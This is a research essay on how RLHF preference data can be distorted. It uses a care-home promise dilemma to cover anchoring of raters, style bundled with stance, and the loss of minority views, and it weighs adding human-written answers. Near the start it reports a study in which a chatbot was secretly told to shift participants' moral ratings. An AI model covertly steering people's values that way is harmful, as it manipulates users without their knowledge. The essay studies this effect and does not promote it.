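Reading a recommendation and comparing two answers are both brief exposures, and in both cases the writer isn't trying to change the rater's mind and can't respond to her objections. Results from these settings don't automatically apply to chatbots instructed to persuade, or vice versa.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied deliberate persuasion in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 participants used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral they found acts such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to lower ratings above five and raise those below. They also talked to a second chatbot that kept the conversation away from morality.

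When the chatbot argued for leniency, ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.1 immediately and were 7.0 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, they rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7, although only 26 participants had given any ratings low enough for the chatbot to argue this way. Ratings after the neutral conversations stayed at about 5.4. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that participants didn't notice the attempt to influence them, but participants may have noticed and not minded.

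The chatbot always pushed ratings toward the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings also tend to drift when people answer a question twice. The neutral condition is a weak check on this because its average started near the middle, so upward and downward drift would cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out such drift. The sample was small and young, and participants had a one-on-one discussion about the act they had judged. For raters, the more relevant finding is that the shifts lasted. *Deflecting the Value Compass* found only temporary shifts after ordinary conversations, so lasting effects may require someone to argue for a position, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

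### Telling learning from anchoring

The main objection to worrying about this is that Ruth may have learned something. If she gives the promise less weight because she read in an answer that a carer can collapse, her new label is better than her old one.

The objection is right about some shifts, so we need a way to identify them. The follow-up a week later is a weaker check than it seems, because a shift can last without being a response to good reasons. In Teng and colleagues' study, the views a chatbot had pushed on participants lasted at least two weeks. Asking Ruth what changed her mind isn't decisive either, since participants in Krügel and colleagues' experiment found arguments plausible without being any more likely to follow the advice.

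A better test is to keep the reasons the same and change something that is not a reason. A shift in judgment is not a response to reasons if it comes from the order of the answers, the addition of an answer nobody would choose, or a recommendation that offers no argument. Suppose that groups of raters like Ruth initially rate the duty to keep the promise at 80 out of 100. One group reads an unrelated text and ends up at 78. A second reads only the sentence "She should put her own health first" and ends up at 65. A third reads the full answer with its arguments and ends up at 60. The full answer lowered the rating by 18 points more than the unrelated text did, but the bare recommendation accounts for 13 of those points and the arguments for only five.

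The same approach works for order and irrelevant options. Two groups who read the same pair of answers in opposite orders have the same reasons available, so their average judgments should match. Adding a clumsy copy of one answer should also leave the result unchanged.

The test is better at detecting anchoring than at showing that raters learned something. Arguments can move people because they are fluent or because nobody answered them, and either could explain the third group's last five points. Raters who read only arguments for release may reach a view they would abandon after hearing the other side. Adding a group that reads equally good arguments for both positions would show how much of the shift depends on hearing only one side.

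The test could also misclassify learning as anchoring. Rating Push before Switch might remind people that diverting the train also kills someone who would otherwise have lived. Because that is relevant, someone who rated Switch first might want to change that rating after reading Push. Schwitzgebel and Cushman allow that order and framing effects may have a rational explanation. Researchers could check for this by letting raters revise all their judgments at the end. Any difference that remained between the groups would be harder to defend as rational.

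Whether an option is irrelevant can itself be a moral question. Wiegmann and Meyer point out that utilitarians, who judge actions by their overall consequences, might think the six-option version brings out people's better judgment, while their opponents might think it corrupts people's judgment. An answer proposing a month of respite care is relevant to the care-home question, since it shows raters that they have more choices than they thought. The test is clean only if the added option is a copy of an existing one that is worse in every respect, and people can disagree about what counts as worse.

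Advice without reasons is the hardest case. It can be sensible to follow someone who usually judges well even if she doesn't explain herself, and the participants who followed ChatGPT's unexplained advice may have believed that the model reflected the considered views of many people. That belief would probably be wrong, because the same model advised both for and against the sacrifice when researchers reworded the question. But a mistaken belief about an adviser differs from being swayed by a number on a wheel, and telling raters how the model's advice varies might correct the belief. Anyone who runs the test should therefore ask raters how reliable they think the model is, and tell one group about the model's record.

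Finally, the test measures average effects across groups. If the effect of an irrelevant change is about as large as the corrected framing effect, a researcher needs roughly 325 people per condition for an 80% chance of detecting it. The result would show how much of the average shift came from something other than reasons, but a developer couldn't use it to determine whether Ruth's label from that afternoon reflects an argument she found convincing.

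## What training does with distorted labels

The developer trains on Ruth's label in the same way, whatever led her to choose it. Training shrinks some distortions in the labels and amplifies others.

### Adding raters

Developers collect several labels per pair so that individual mistakes cancel out. Suppose each rater independently picks a promise-keeping answer over a releasing one with probability 0.6. The majority picks it 68% of the time with five raters, 85% with 25, and 98% with 101. The raters don't have to be alike. If each is equally likely to be someone who picks the answer 80% of the time or someone who picks it 40% of the time, the chance per rater is still 0.6 and the majority percentages are the same.

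Now suppose that reading the model's answers has moved every rater's probability of picking the promise-keeping answer to 0.4. A majority of five raters then picks it 32% of the time, and a majority of 101 picks it 2% of the time. Adding raters makes the majority more likely to reflect the shifted view.

Majority voting also magnifies shifts smaller than a move from 0.6 to 0.4. McDonald and colleagues' corrected framing effect is about 55% support against 45%. A majority of five would turn that into 59% against 41%, and a majority of 101 would turn it into 84% against 16%. Raters who judge the same pair read the same wording, so they share any shift it causes. Showing half of them a differently worded pair would help more than doubling their number.

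### Style and stance in the reward model

A label records which answer won, but not why. Suppose that in a batch of care-home pairs, every warm answer releases the daughter from her promise and every curt one tells her to keep it. The warm answers win 88% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2 points. A reward model could attribute both points to warmth, both to the advice, or one to each. All three versions fit the labels equally well, and their predictions differ only for answers that no rater in this batch has seen, such as a warm one that tells her to keep the promise.

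*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) makes the general point that training on distorted labels can reward both quality and a bias that accompanies it. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) adds that a reward model may learn to favor long or polite answers instead of good ones.

Real data are less extreme than the care-home batch. Most pairs contain two answers with the same stance, and when those differ in warmth, a reward model can learn how much warmth alone affects raters' choices. It could then attribute only the rest of the preference to the advice. This fails if the promise-keeping answers are worse in some way that never varies in the other pairs, such as reading like a caricature of people who hold that view.

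*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a reward model's scores depend on style. It compared two open reward models, one trained on general tasks such as summarizing and the other also trained on the 160,800 pairs of Anthropic's HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo marked each text for 19 features, including helpfulness and harmlessness, which the labels should teach, and 17 others such as eloquence. A regression then estimated how many points each feature adds to the score with the prompt and the other features held fixed.

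In the model trained on HH-RLHF, harmlessness added 2.09 points and eloquence added 0.81, on a scale that ran from −8.5 to 6.2. In the other model, harmlessness subtracted 0.85 points and eloquence added 1.40. Training on human labels therefore reduced the reward for eloquence, but an eloquent answer still gains 0.81 points whatever it recommends. If the language model writes its default stance eloquently and other stances clumsily, training will favor the default stance even when the reward model scores the stances themselves equally.

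Revel and colleagues also had a model rewrite a random 1% of the texts, changing the tone but keeping the meaning. The reward model's agreement with the raters fell from 74% to 71%. When the rewrite made the rater's chosen answer sound less positive, the odds of the reward model disagreeing with the rater rose by 13%, a small effect.

The 26% of pairs that the reward model got wrong before any rewriting are harder to interpret. Revel and colleagues think that confusing data explain much of the disagreement, since GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness between the two texts in 73% of pairs. Some raters may also have had reasons that neither model picked up. On a moral question, overruling those raters would remove their view from the data.

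In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues looked for such features without choosing them in advance. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a type of neural network, to express the difference between the embeddings of the two answers in each pair through a few of 32 features. A language model described each feature in words. The researchers then estimated how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning when length stays the same. The table gives some of their results. LMArena is a website where users vote between chatbots.

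| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Practical steps instead of advice about mindset | +17 |
| Community Alignment | Optimistic, leaves out criticism | +12 |
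| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |

The sustainability result shows how hard it is to infer raters' moral views from such data. Raters might have disagreed with environmental values, or they might have disliked being lectured about carbon when they asked for a hotel. Movva and colleagues note that their features correlate with raters' choices but may not cause them, and that a model can learn them anyway. A language model trained on these labels would probably mention sustainability less often, whatever the raters' reasons were.

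The type of feature depended on how the developers produced the answers. In PRISM, answers differed mainly in tone and in whether they engaged with the question. In Community Alignment, which used negatively correlated sampling, they differed more in content. Stance can therefore be bundled with style only when the answers vary in stance, and offering a wider range of answers without matching their quality could increase this bundling.

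### Wrong labels that accuracy scores miss

Wu, whose experiment showed that human raters rarely notice a swapped choice, also tested how wrong labels affect reward models. Wu reversed a random share of the labels in HH-RLHF, trained reward models on the result, and tested them on 8,552 pairs that kept their original labels. Wu measured signal strength as the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. The gap halved when about 16% of the training labels were reversed for a model with 86 million parameters, and 33% for one with 2 billion.

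Accuracy, the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the chosen answer higher, fell only slightly. For the smaller model, it dropped by 0.9 points when Wu reversed 10% of the labels, 2.5 points at 20% and 4.5 points at 30%. The Bradley-Terry formula helps to explain this. If raters pick one answer over another 88% of the time, the formula gives a score gap of 2. Reversing a random 20% of their labels lowers the recorded share to 73%, which gives a gap of about 1. The gap halves, but the same answer still scores higher, and accuracy depends only on the order.

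Wu then reversed 30% of the labels selectively. Reversing the labels on the closest pairs made the smaller model disagree with a model trained on the original labels in 40% of test pairs, almost as many as when half of all labels were reversed at random (44%). Reversing the labels on the clearest pairs changed only 23%. Wu argues that reward models learn disproportionately from close pairs. This result is surprising, because labels on close pairs should carry the least information, so it needs replicating. If it holds, reward models are vulnerable to distorted labels on moral questions, where raters often choose between two versions of the same advice.

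Wu also tested how reversed labels affect the answers a developer ends up with. Reward models picked the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and the reward model trained on the original labels graded the picks. The model trained with half the labels reversed picked answers no better than random ones. Its own scores still rose steadily with the number of answers, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the picks were improving.

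These label swaps were random or targeted, not caused by anchoring. Random swaps mainly made the reward model less confident, and its confident mistakes didn't become more common. Anchored raters all lean the same way, so their labels could produce a reward model that confidently favors the default stance. Wu's figures don't show how many anchored labels that would take, and they come from two small models and one dataset, in which Wu estimates that 10–15% of the labels were already wrong.

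Accuracy would probably be even less useful for detecting anchoring. Wu's test pairs kept their original labels, but a developer's test labels usually come from the same raters as the training labels, so a reward model would score well for reproducing the raters' shift. Similarly, GPT-4's measured performance rose when Schroeder and colleagues graded it against labels from annotators who had seen its suggestions.

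Anchoring would also change few labels. In the earlier example, it made Ruth 15 percentage points less likely to pick the promise-keeping answer. Such an answer appears in about 8% of pairs, so anchoring changes roughly 1.2% of her labels. Wu's smaller model lost less than a percentage point of accuracy when 10% of the labels were wrong.

### One round of training on the care-home prompt

Standard RLHF trains the language model to get a high score without moving too far from where it started. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, write the objective as the expected score minus β times the distance between the new model's probabilities and the old one's. The developer chooses β, and a larger value keeps the model closer to its starting point. If training reaches the best possible solution, the new probability of an answer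 $y$ is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $r(y)$ is the answer's score and $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer's old probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with its score.

Suppose again that 4% of the model's answers tell the daughter to keep her promise and the other 96% release her from it. Give the default stance, releasing her, a score of 0 and set β to 1. If the promise-keeping answers score 0.5 lower, their weight falls from 0.04 to 0.04 × 0.607 = 0.024, and their share falls to 0.024 / (0.96 + 0.024) = 2.5%. If they score 1 higher, their share rises to 10%. The table also gives the chance that the next pair, drawn independently from the new model, contains at least one promise-keeping answer.

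| Score relative to the default stance | How often raters pick it over the default | Share of answers after training | Pairs that contain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 38% | 2.5% | 5% |
| 0 | 50% | 4% | 8% |
| +1 | 73% | 10% | 19% |

Prose quality alone could explain the difference between the first and last rows. Suppose raters would favor a well-written promise-keeping answer by 1 point, but the model writes such answers so awkwardly that they lose 1.5 points. The score is then −0.5, so training makes the stance rarer even though most raters agree with it. Anchoring could have the same effect by lowering the raters' own opinion of the advice.

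Majority voting before training makes the loss larger. If individual raters pick the promise-keeping answer 38% of the time, a majority of five picks it 28% of the time. A reward model fitted to the majority labels would put the answer 0.95 points behind instead of 0.5, and its share would fall to 1.6%.

If each round starts from the previous model and the score stays at −0.5, the share falls from 4% to 2.5%, 1.5% and 0.9%. After three rounds, fewer than one pair in fifty would contain the stance. The pairs that could correct the score also become rarer. Before training, about 77 in 1,000 pairs set a promise-keeping answer against a releasing one, and 48 do after one round at −0.5.

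The calculation assumes that all answers with the same stance score the same, that the reward model scores a stance accurately after seeing few examples of it, and that training reaches the optimum. The size of the change depends heavily on β, but the direction doesn't. At β = 0.1, a single round at −0.5 would cut the share from 4% to about 0.03%, and a round at +1 would raise it above 99%.

Xiao and colleagues show that the starting model's leaning persists after training even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. In the last row of the table, for example, raters choose the promise-keeping answer 73% of the time, but the trained model gives it 10% of the time. They also show that maximizing the score without a penalty for moving away from the starting model would be worse. If 51% of raters preferred one answer and 49% the other, the model would learn to give the majority's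 answer every time.

### What real training runs do

Measurements of training suggest that the effect is often much weaker than the formula implies. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the stances of small Llama and Qwen models through training by asking them 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. Stances moved most during supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Later training on two popular preference datasets changed them little, which Bhatia and colleagues attribute to the chosen and rejected answers differing mostly in length, tone and style.

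Their results vary more than that summary suggests. On climate change, the share of supportive answers rose by 1, 20 or 27 points, depending on the training method. If better-written responses also tended to be supportive, training could produce such a rise even when few pairs compared different stances, but they didn't test for this.

They then made the difference in stance explicit. A model wrote one supporting and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, and one version of the data always labeled the supporting answer as preferred. Direct preference optimization raised a Llama model's support on immigration by 53 points, and a simpler variant raised it by 15. Proximal policy optimization, the classic method that uses a reward model, did not change it. The labels were identical in all three cases, so distorted labels might change the model's advice a great deal or hardly at all, depending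 on the training method.

The formula describes the end point of training, but these runs evidently stopped at different points. Proximal policy optimization moved the model further when the researchers lowered β, as the formula implies, but they report the reverse for direct preference optimization. This may be because one side won every comparison, so no finite score gap fits the labels best and training never converges.

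The experiment supports the formula in one respect. Direct preference optimization strengthened a stance the model already leaned toward, but moved the model only part of the way toward one it rarely took. In the formula, an advantage of 1 point adds 6 percentage points to a stance the model takes 4% of the time and 24 to one it takes 40% of the time.

If supervised fine-tuning sets most of a model's stances, distorted labels matter less than the example answers. But models often write those answers too. One of the two example sets, WildChat, consists of people's conversations with GPT-3.5, and 72% of the relevant answers sampled from it were neutral. The models trained on it also became more neutral.

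### What would break the cycle

The cycle in the care-home example depends on the latest model writing each round's options and on the rare stance scoring below the default. A developer could take the options from another source, or use negatively correlated sampling to make the stance appear more often. More comparisons would correct the stance's score if it was low because the reward model had seen too few examples. If the score is low because the answers are badly written, it would stay near −0.5 and only the estimate would become more precise.

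Xiao and colleagues propose a change to the training objective that would help with a different part of the problem. It replaces the penalty for moving away from the old model with a term that rewards varied output. The new probabilities then depend only on the scores, so a promise-keeping answer that raters choose 38% of the time would make up 38% of the answers if there were one of each kind. In tests on two language models, a version of this method reduced the mismatch with the reward model by 29% and 41%. However, the method counts individual answers, so a stance with many possible phrasings would probably get more than its share, as Xu and colleagues found for inclusive learning. It also reproduces whatever the reward model has learned, including any bundling.

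Developers could also add the rare stance to the examples for supervised fine-tuning, where Bhatia and colleagues saw the largest changes. That bypasses the raters, so it makes sense only if the developers have already decided how often the model should take the stance. If they want the raters to decide, the raters need to see promise-keeping advice that is as well written as the default advice. A model that gives promise-keeping advice in 4% of its answers may not be able to write it that well.

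## Adding answers written by people

Ruth could write that advice herself, and so could anyone else who thinks the daughter should keep her promise. A developer can include their views by showing raters a human answer beside the model's, letting raters write in their own answer, having people edit the model's answer, or collecting people's stances and drafting an answer for each in the same style.

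### A human answer among the options

Answers written by people were common in early preference data. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers at OpenAI had people compare summaries of Reddit posts. About 28,000 of the roughly 65,000 comparisons included a reference summary, which the post's author had written.

The researchers presumably wanted something to compare the model with, rather than a wider range of views, since a summary rarely takes a moral position. On a moral question, though, a human answer would help with omission if the writer holds a view that the model leaves out. Ruth could pick an answer by someone who had cared for a parent at home and kept the promise. The human answer might also weaken anchoring a little, because raters would read a case for keeping the promise as well as the model's case against it. But it could easily make bundling worse,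 because human and model answers differ in much more than their stance.

Some recent datasets contain no answers written by people. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 40,000 comparisons from Nvidia in which 17 models wrote all the answers. Models also wrote the answers in Community Alignment.

### How human text fares against model text

In the summarization project, raters preferred a small model's summaries to the human ones 61% of the time. For a larger model the figure was about 65%, even after the researchers adjusted for length. The human summaries came from Reddit users, who probably don't polish them, so they may have been easy to beat. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) reported that crowdworkers often preferred GPT-4's answers to human ones on tasks such as continuing a dialogue. Those who chose GPT-4's answers liked their length, elegant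 style and amount of information, while those who chose the human answers liked their brevity.

Comparisons from 2025 and 2026 don't show a general preference for model text. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025), ten native speakers of Chinese, Russian or Arabic could choose a human text, either of two machine versions of it, or none of the three. They chose the human text about half of the time. The human and machine texts could still be evenly matched if the two machine versions were so alike that they split the remaining votes. If the raters judged each version on its merits, the Bradley-Terry formula implies that the human text would beat either machine version about two times in three.

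Raters seemed more likely to prefer the human text when they could identify it. On Chinese essays and question-and-answer posts, they identified it almost every time and generally preferred it. On Russian and Arabic summaries and Arabic tweets, they often guessed wrong and chose machine text at least two thirds of the time. These are different kinds of text, so the raters may have just liked human essays and disliked human tweets. But among three people who judged the same Russian news stories, the one who always identified the human text preferred it, while the other two were less accurate and preferred machine text. All ten raters worked on language technology, and ordinary raters would probably recognize model text less often.

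The texts closest to the care-home prompt were 100 emotional questions from Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. Three of the four raters preferred the machine's answers, and the fourth disliked both the human and the machine answers in 22% of cases. Some of the human answers were mean-spirited. Someone paid to advise the daughter would presumably be kinder than an anonymous stranger, so this result may reflect the source of the human text more than how well people can give advice.

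Results for other kinds of writing vary. Raters in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) tended to prefer scientific text that a model had improved, especially for clarity and excitement, but they disagreed about which version was more trustworthy and authentic. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people rated human and model stories about equally on most qualities, but rated the models' stories higher on authenticity and elaboration. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025) found that raters preferred the model's replies less than half the time. Their ratings of the model also fell as conversations went on, while their ratings of human replies held steady. Overall, human answers don't seem to have a large or predictable disadvantage among human raters.

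Automatic scorers are more one-sided than human raters. A language model that judged the stories gave every model-written one a perfect score on six qualities, including originality, and gave the human ones lower and more varied scores. Lee, Tack and Shin (2024), in *ReMoDetect*, found that a reward model's scores could detect model text well. In one test, a randomly chosen GPT-4 story scored higher than a randomly chosen human one 93% of the time. *ReMoDetect* compares this to a Go program that trains to win and ends up beating human experts, because models trained to write what people are predicted to prefer get higher predicted scores than people do. *RewardBench 2* (2025) adds that reward models slightly favor text from the model they were built on. If a developer adds human answers but has a model judge them, the human answers will probably score lower.

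### What a mixed pair records

Suppose that people write all the promise-keeping answers and a model writes all the releasing ones. Each choice between stances is then also a choice between authors. If raters are evenly divided over the promise but prefer model prose as much as they did in the summarization project, the promise-keeping answers will win only 39% of the time. A reward model would score them about 0.45 below the default stance. By the formula in the previous section, one round of training (with β at 1) would then cut their share of the model's answers from 4% to 2.6%. Adding human answers to represent a neglected view would therefore make the model express that view less often.

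The error could also go the other way, since raters who recognize human writing may favor it. The experts in Wang, Xing and colleagues' study correctly identified the author 87.6% of the time on average. Model text was recognizable by its headings and bullet points, its even tone, and its general statements where a person would have given a name, a date or a place. A label from a mixed pair might therefore reflect the rater's opinion of AI writing rather than her opinion of the promise.

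A developer could separate the effect of stance from the effect of authorship by having people and the model each write both stances. Suppose the promise-keeping answer wins 39% of the time when a person wrote it and a model wrote its rival, and 61% of the time when the authors are swapped. Raters are then evenly divided on whether to keep the promise, and the 22-point difference comes from authorship. This works only if both authors write both stances reasonably well, which is doubtful for a model that seldom takes one of them. A person who disagrees with a stance may not write it well either.

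### Write-in answers

With a write-in, Ruth types her own advice when nothing on the screen matches it. This addresses omission more directly than adding an answer written by someone else, because no one has to guess which view is missing. It doesn't address anchoring, because she has already read the model's answers before she starts typing.

Write-ins would be most useful for comparisons that developers now throw away. Raters for *HelpSteer3-Preference* could mark a pair "neither response is valid", and the team removed any pair that at least one of its three to five raters marked this way. It also removed pairs on which raters still disagreed widely after it had set aside outlying ratings, on the grounds that the task was too subjective or the raters had missed something. These rules are sensible for a dataset about general helpfulness, but on the care-home prompt either rule could remove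 Ruth's objection, which a single sentence from her would explain.

Raters would probably use a write-in box less often than they have reason to. Schuman's survey respondents rarely gave answers that weren't on the list, and in Beck and colleagues' experiment, annotators who had to type a correction rejected fewer claims. A developer could avoid some of this underuse by asking every rater for a line of advice, whichever answer they pick. This is a small request, since the *HelpSteer3-Preference* raters already wrote 10 to 50 words to justify each choice.

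Turning a write-in into training data is harder. Assuming that Ruth prefers her own answer to both of the model's gives two new comparisons, but she may be generous toward her own work. Her answer might also be three plain sentences beside two polished paragraphs, and the reward model could learn from these labels that raters like short, plain answers. It would be better to have someone turn Ruth's advice into a full answer, then show it to other raters.

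A model can do that part. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), researchers wrote comments on summaries of 100 Reddit posts, and GPT-3 wrote 20 revisions of each summary. The researchers kept the revision whose embedding was closest to that of the comment. Ruth would only have to write "Tell her to keep the promise and get help at home". But embeddings are a poor way to pick the best revision on a moral question, because a revision that argues against keeping the promise and getting help could also have an embedding very close to that of her comment.

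### Edits of the model's answer

Editing an answer takes less effort than writing one from scratch, and it produces full-length answers. The largest example here is *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from which the preference dataset took its prompts and answers. Three to five people commented on each model answer, and different people then edited the answer to follow those comments, producing 14,461 human-edited answers.

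An answer's stance is unlikely to change under this procedure. Suppose four people call the warm answer mostly helpful, and Ruth calls it not helpful because it ignores the option of help at home. The team kept only the comments of the three people whose ratings agreed most, so Ruth's comment would never reach the editor. If most of the five had agreed with her, the team would have dropped the answer, because it thought answers that most people called "not helpful" needed a complete rewrite. Her complaint could reach the editor only if several people made it and rated the answer somewhere in the middle.

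It wouldn't help if Ruth were the editor, because the team counted an edit as bad if it was based on the editor's own opinion rather than the comments. Such edits were common early in the project, and the team later used them as examples of what a model should avoid. The rule makes sense for training a model to follow feedback. But if the aim were to learn what people would advise the daughter, the rejected edits might be the most informative part of the data.

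Even good edits seem to stay close to the draft. When the team trained a model on the edits, the model returned the original answer unchanged in a substantial fraction of cases. The team thinks this is because human editors keep most of the draft's wording, so a model can do fairly well in training by copying. Average length also barely changed for general prompts, from 1,715 to 1,749 characters. These results don't prove that editors accepted the drafts' moral positions, since the prompts weren't chosen for their moral content and the instructions discouraged independent changes. But an editor starts from a given text and adjusts it, which is how Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring.

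A researcher could measure the effect by giving half of a group of writers the care-home prompt alone and the other half the prompt with the model's draft to edit. If 40% of those who wrote from scratch advised keeping the promise and only 30% of those who edited the draft did, the draft would have changed the advice of a quarter of the writers who would otherwise have advised keeping it. The study would need about 350 writers in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

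Edits are better suited to reducing bundling, provided the developer gives instructions opposite to those for *HelpSteer3*. Suppose Ruth keeps the warm answer's sympathetic opening, length and tone, but replaces the advice with "A carer three mornings a week might let you keep your promise without wearing yourself out". The two answers now differ almost only in their advice. If raters prefer one, its warmth can't be the reason, and the reward model can learn only from the stance. Pairs like this would be useful even if the original options had included Ruth's stance.

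### Collecting stances and drafting them in one style

Developers can also collect positions from people and have a single writer, usually a model, turn each one into an answer of the same length, layout and warmth. This separates what people would advise from how well they write. Collecting the positions addresses omission, and drafting the answers uniformly addresses bundling. The method reduces anchoring only in that raters would read several sides.

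Collecting the common stances takes few people. If 40% of people would advise keeping the promise, five people chosen at random would include at least one of them 92% of the time. A model that gives this advice in 4% of its answers would have to write more than 60 answers for the same chance. Rarer views take more people, and a 90% chance of including a view that 5% hold requires 45 writers. The writers also have to come from the population whose views the developer wants, since five people from a labelling company would show only what is common among its workers.

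Tools already exist for collecting and selecting positions. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* describes Pol.is, a platform where participants submit short statements and vote on one another's. *Habermolt* (2026), which proposes AI representatives for public deliberation, cites a method by Fish and colleagues for choosing a set of statements that proportionally represents people's free-form opinions. Proportional selection would suit option sets better than a fixed threshold when there are many small groups of opinion, though four answers on the screen will still leave out some views.

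The best evidence on the drafting step comes from the Habermas Machine, the system that writes statements for small discussion groups. Tessler et al. compared it with human mediators in 75 groups of six. One randomly chosen member of each group acted as mediator, and was trained and promised a generous bonus for every statement the group preferred. The other members each wrote a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The mediator and the machine each used these paragraphs to draft a statement of the group's shared view, and the members ranked the two. They preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time.

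This is a fairer test of writing than most, because the machine and the human mediator worked from the same opinions. The machine's statements were longer (126 words against 105), and length affected ratings, but members still agreed with the machine's statements more after the researchers adjusted for length. A separate group of 155 people found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. They thought the human statements were more likely to express the mediator's own opinion. They saw no difference in how fairly the two summarized the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

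The mediators were not professionals, so skilled writers might have done better. A 56% preference also corresponds to a score gap of only 0.24, smaller than the gap in the summarization project. If a human draft of the promise-keeping answer had that disadvantage, raters who would pick it 73% of the time on its merits would pick it 68% of the time. That distortion is modest for a popular view, but if raters were evenly divided, it would make the answer appear to be a minority view.

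Participants seem to have accepted the machine's drafts as their own words. At the end of each round in the main experiments, they reported no change of view 60% of the time, but 67% of the time they said that the group statement expressed their current view better than the paragraph they had written. So in at least 27% of cases, participants reported no change of view but still preferred the drafted statement to their own paragraph. That is encouraging for redrafting, but Wu's participants also defended answers they hadn't chosen, so a writer's approval of a redraft isn't strong proof that it kept her stance. Asking her whether the redraft gives the daughter the same advice would be a better check than asking whether she likes it.

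A person's drafts might have moved opinions as much as the machine's did. In an exploratory analysis by Tessler et al., views within a group converged similarly in the rounds that the human mediator won. The researchers infer that the mediation procedure may cause the convergence, whoever drafts the statement. But those rounds may be unusual, since the winning mediators presumably wrote well or had easier groups.

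The machine looks for a statement that most of a group can accept, which is the wrong aim for an option set. It writes many candidate statements, predicts how each member would rank them, and returns the winner of a simulated election. Its voting rule also keeps near-identical candidates from splitting the vote, the problem Xu and colleagues found in RLHF. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports an objection from Volpe, who argues that treating consensus as the goal of deliberation misreads the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. The problem for raters is more practical. Ruth and Paul might both accept a statement that caring for a parent is hard and families should talk about it, but choosing between two such statements wouldn't show what either thinks about the promise. A drafter for option sets should instead be judged on whether the people who hold each stance recognize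 it as their own.

Tessler et al. also found that their machine, a fine-tuned version of an older model, did better than a newer, larger model that had only been given instructions. A developer who asks a chatbot to improve the wording of Ruth's advice might therefore get a less faithful version than these results suggest, although models have improved since.

Redrafting can also remove part of what a person meant. Wang, Xing and colleagues found that model text lacked the regional, cultural and religious nuance of human text. When models were instructed to close the gap, the rate at which experts correctly distinguished model text from human text fell from 87.6% to 72.5%, but cultural nuance remained difficult for the models. If a contributor writes "You gave your word before God", a redraft might say that "honoring commitments can be an important part of your values". Both versions recommend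 keeping the promise, but a religious rater may find only the original convincing. According to the deliberation essay, models may also be less accurate at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English. Contributors who struggle to explain themselves could end up with the least faithful drafts.

### Whether the human answers are independent

All four methods assume that a human answer reflects a human view, which is less certain when the writer can use a chatbot. Both Nvidia datasets forbade annotators to use language models, but a company can't easily enforce such a rule on people who work remotely. Schaeffer and colleagues suspected that models had written most of the answers they collected from people.

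Screening out chatbot answers by their style would also remove many genuine ones. Suppose a fifth of the submitted answers come from chatbots, and a reviewer identifies both kinds correctly 87.6% of the time, like the experts in Wang, Xing and colleagues' study. Then 36% of the answers she rejects will be genuine. At 72.5%, the experts' accuracy once models had instructions to hide the signs, that share rises to 60%. Real accuracy would probably be lower still, since most of those tests showed the human and machine texts side by side, which made them easier to tell apart. Genuine writers with a tidy, formal style would be most at risk, so the filter could also change which views remain.

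A model can also influence writers who don't copy its text. In the co-writing experiment, one short task with a model's suggestions slightly shifted people's stated opinions. If contributors wrote their care-home advice with an assistant that favors putting one's own health first, some would presumably follow its suggestions and come to agree with them. The developer would then collect answers that were labeled as human but repeated the model's default stance. Editing model drafts carries the same risk, but the risk is more obvious because every editor starts from the model's text.

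The developer needs people to supply the stance, so letting them use a chatbot to polish their prose does less damage than it may seem. If Ruth decides on her advice and then asks a chatbot to tidy up her sentences, the result is close to a redraft in one style. If she asks the chatbot what the daughter should do, her answer adds nothing the model couldn't have supplied. A ban on chatbots would rule out both uses and is hard to enforce. It would be better to ask for a single sentence of advice, which takes less time to write than to generate, and leave the rest of the writing until later.

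### Cost, weaker writers and a model's own samples

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* called it "prohibitively expensive" to collect human demonstrations, meaning complete answers for the model to imitate. Short stances cost much less. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments had five minutes to write their opinions, which averaged 65 words. Five writers would spend a combined 25 minutes on each prompt, or about 21,000 hours on the 50,000 prompts in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*. Most of those prompts ask for recipes or code and wouldn't justify the expense. If 1,000 of them were contested moral questions, writing stances for only those would take about 420 hours, though someone would first have to decide which questions are contested.

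Weak writing is a bigger problem when raters see human answers directly than when developers only collect people's stances. The trained and well-paid mediators still lost to a model slightly more than half the time, and anonymous answers from the internet can be unkind as well as badly written. A developer could hire professional writers, but they may share an outlook, so the better prose could come with a narrower range of views.

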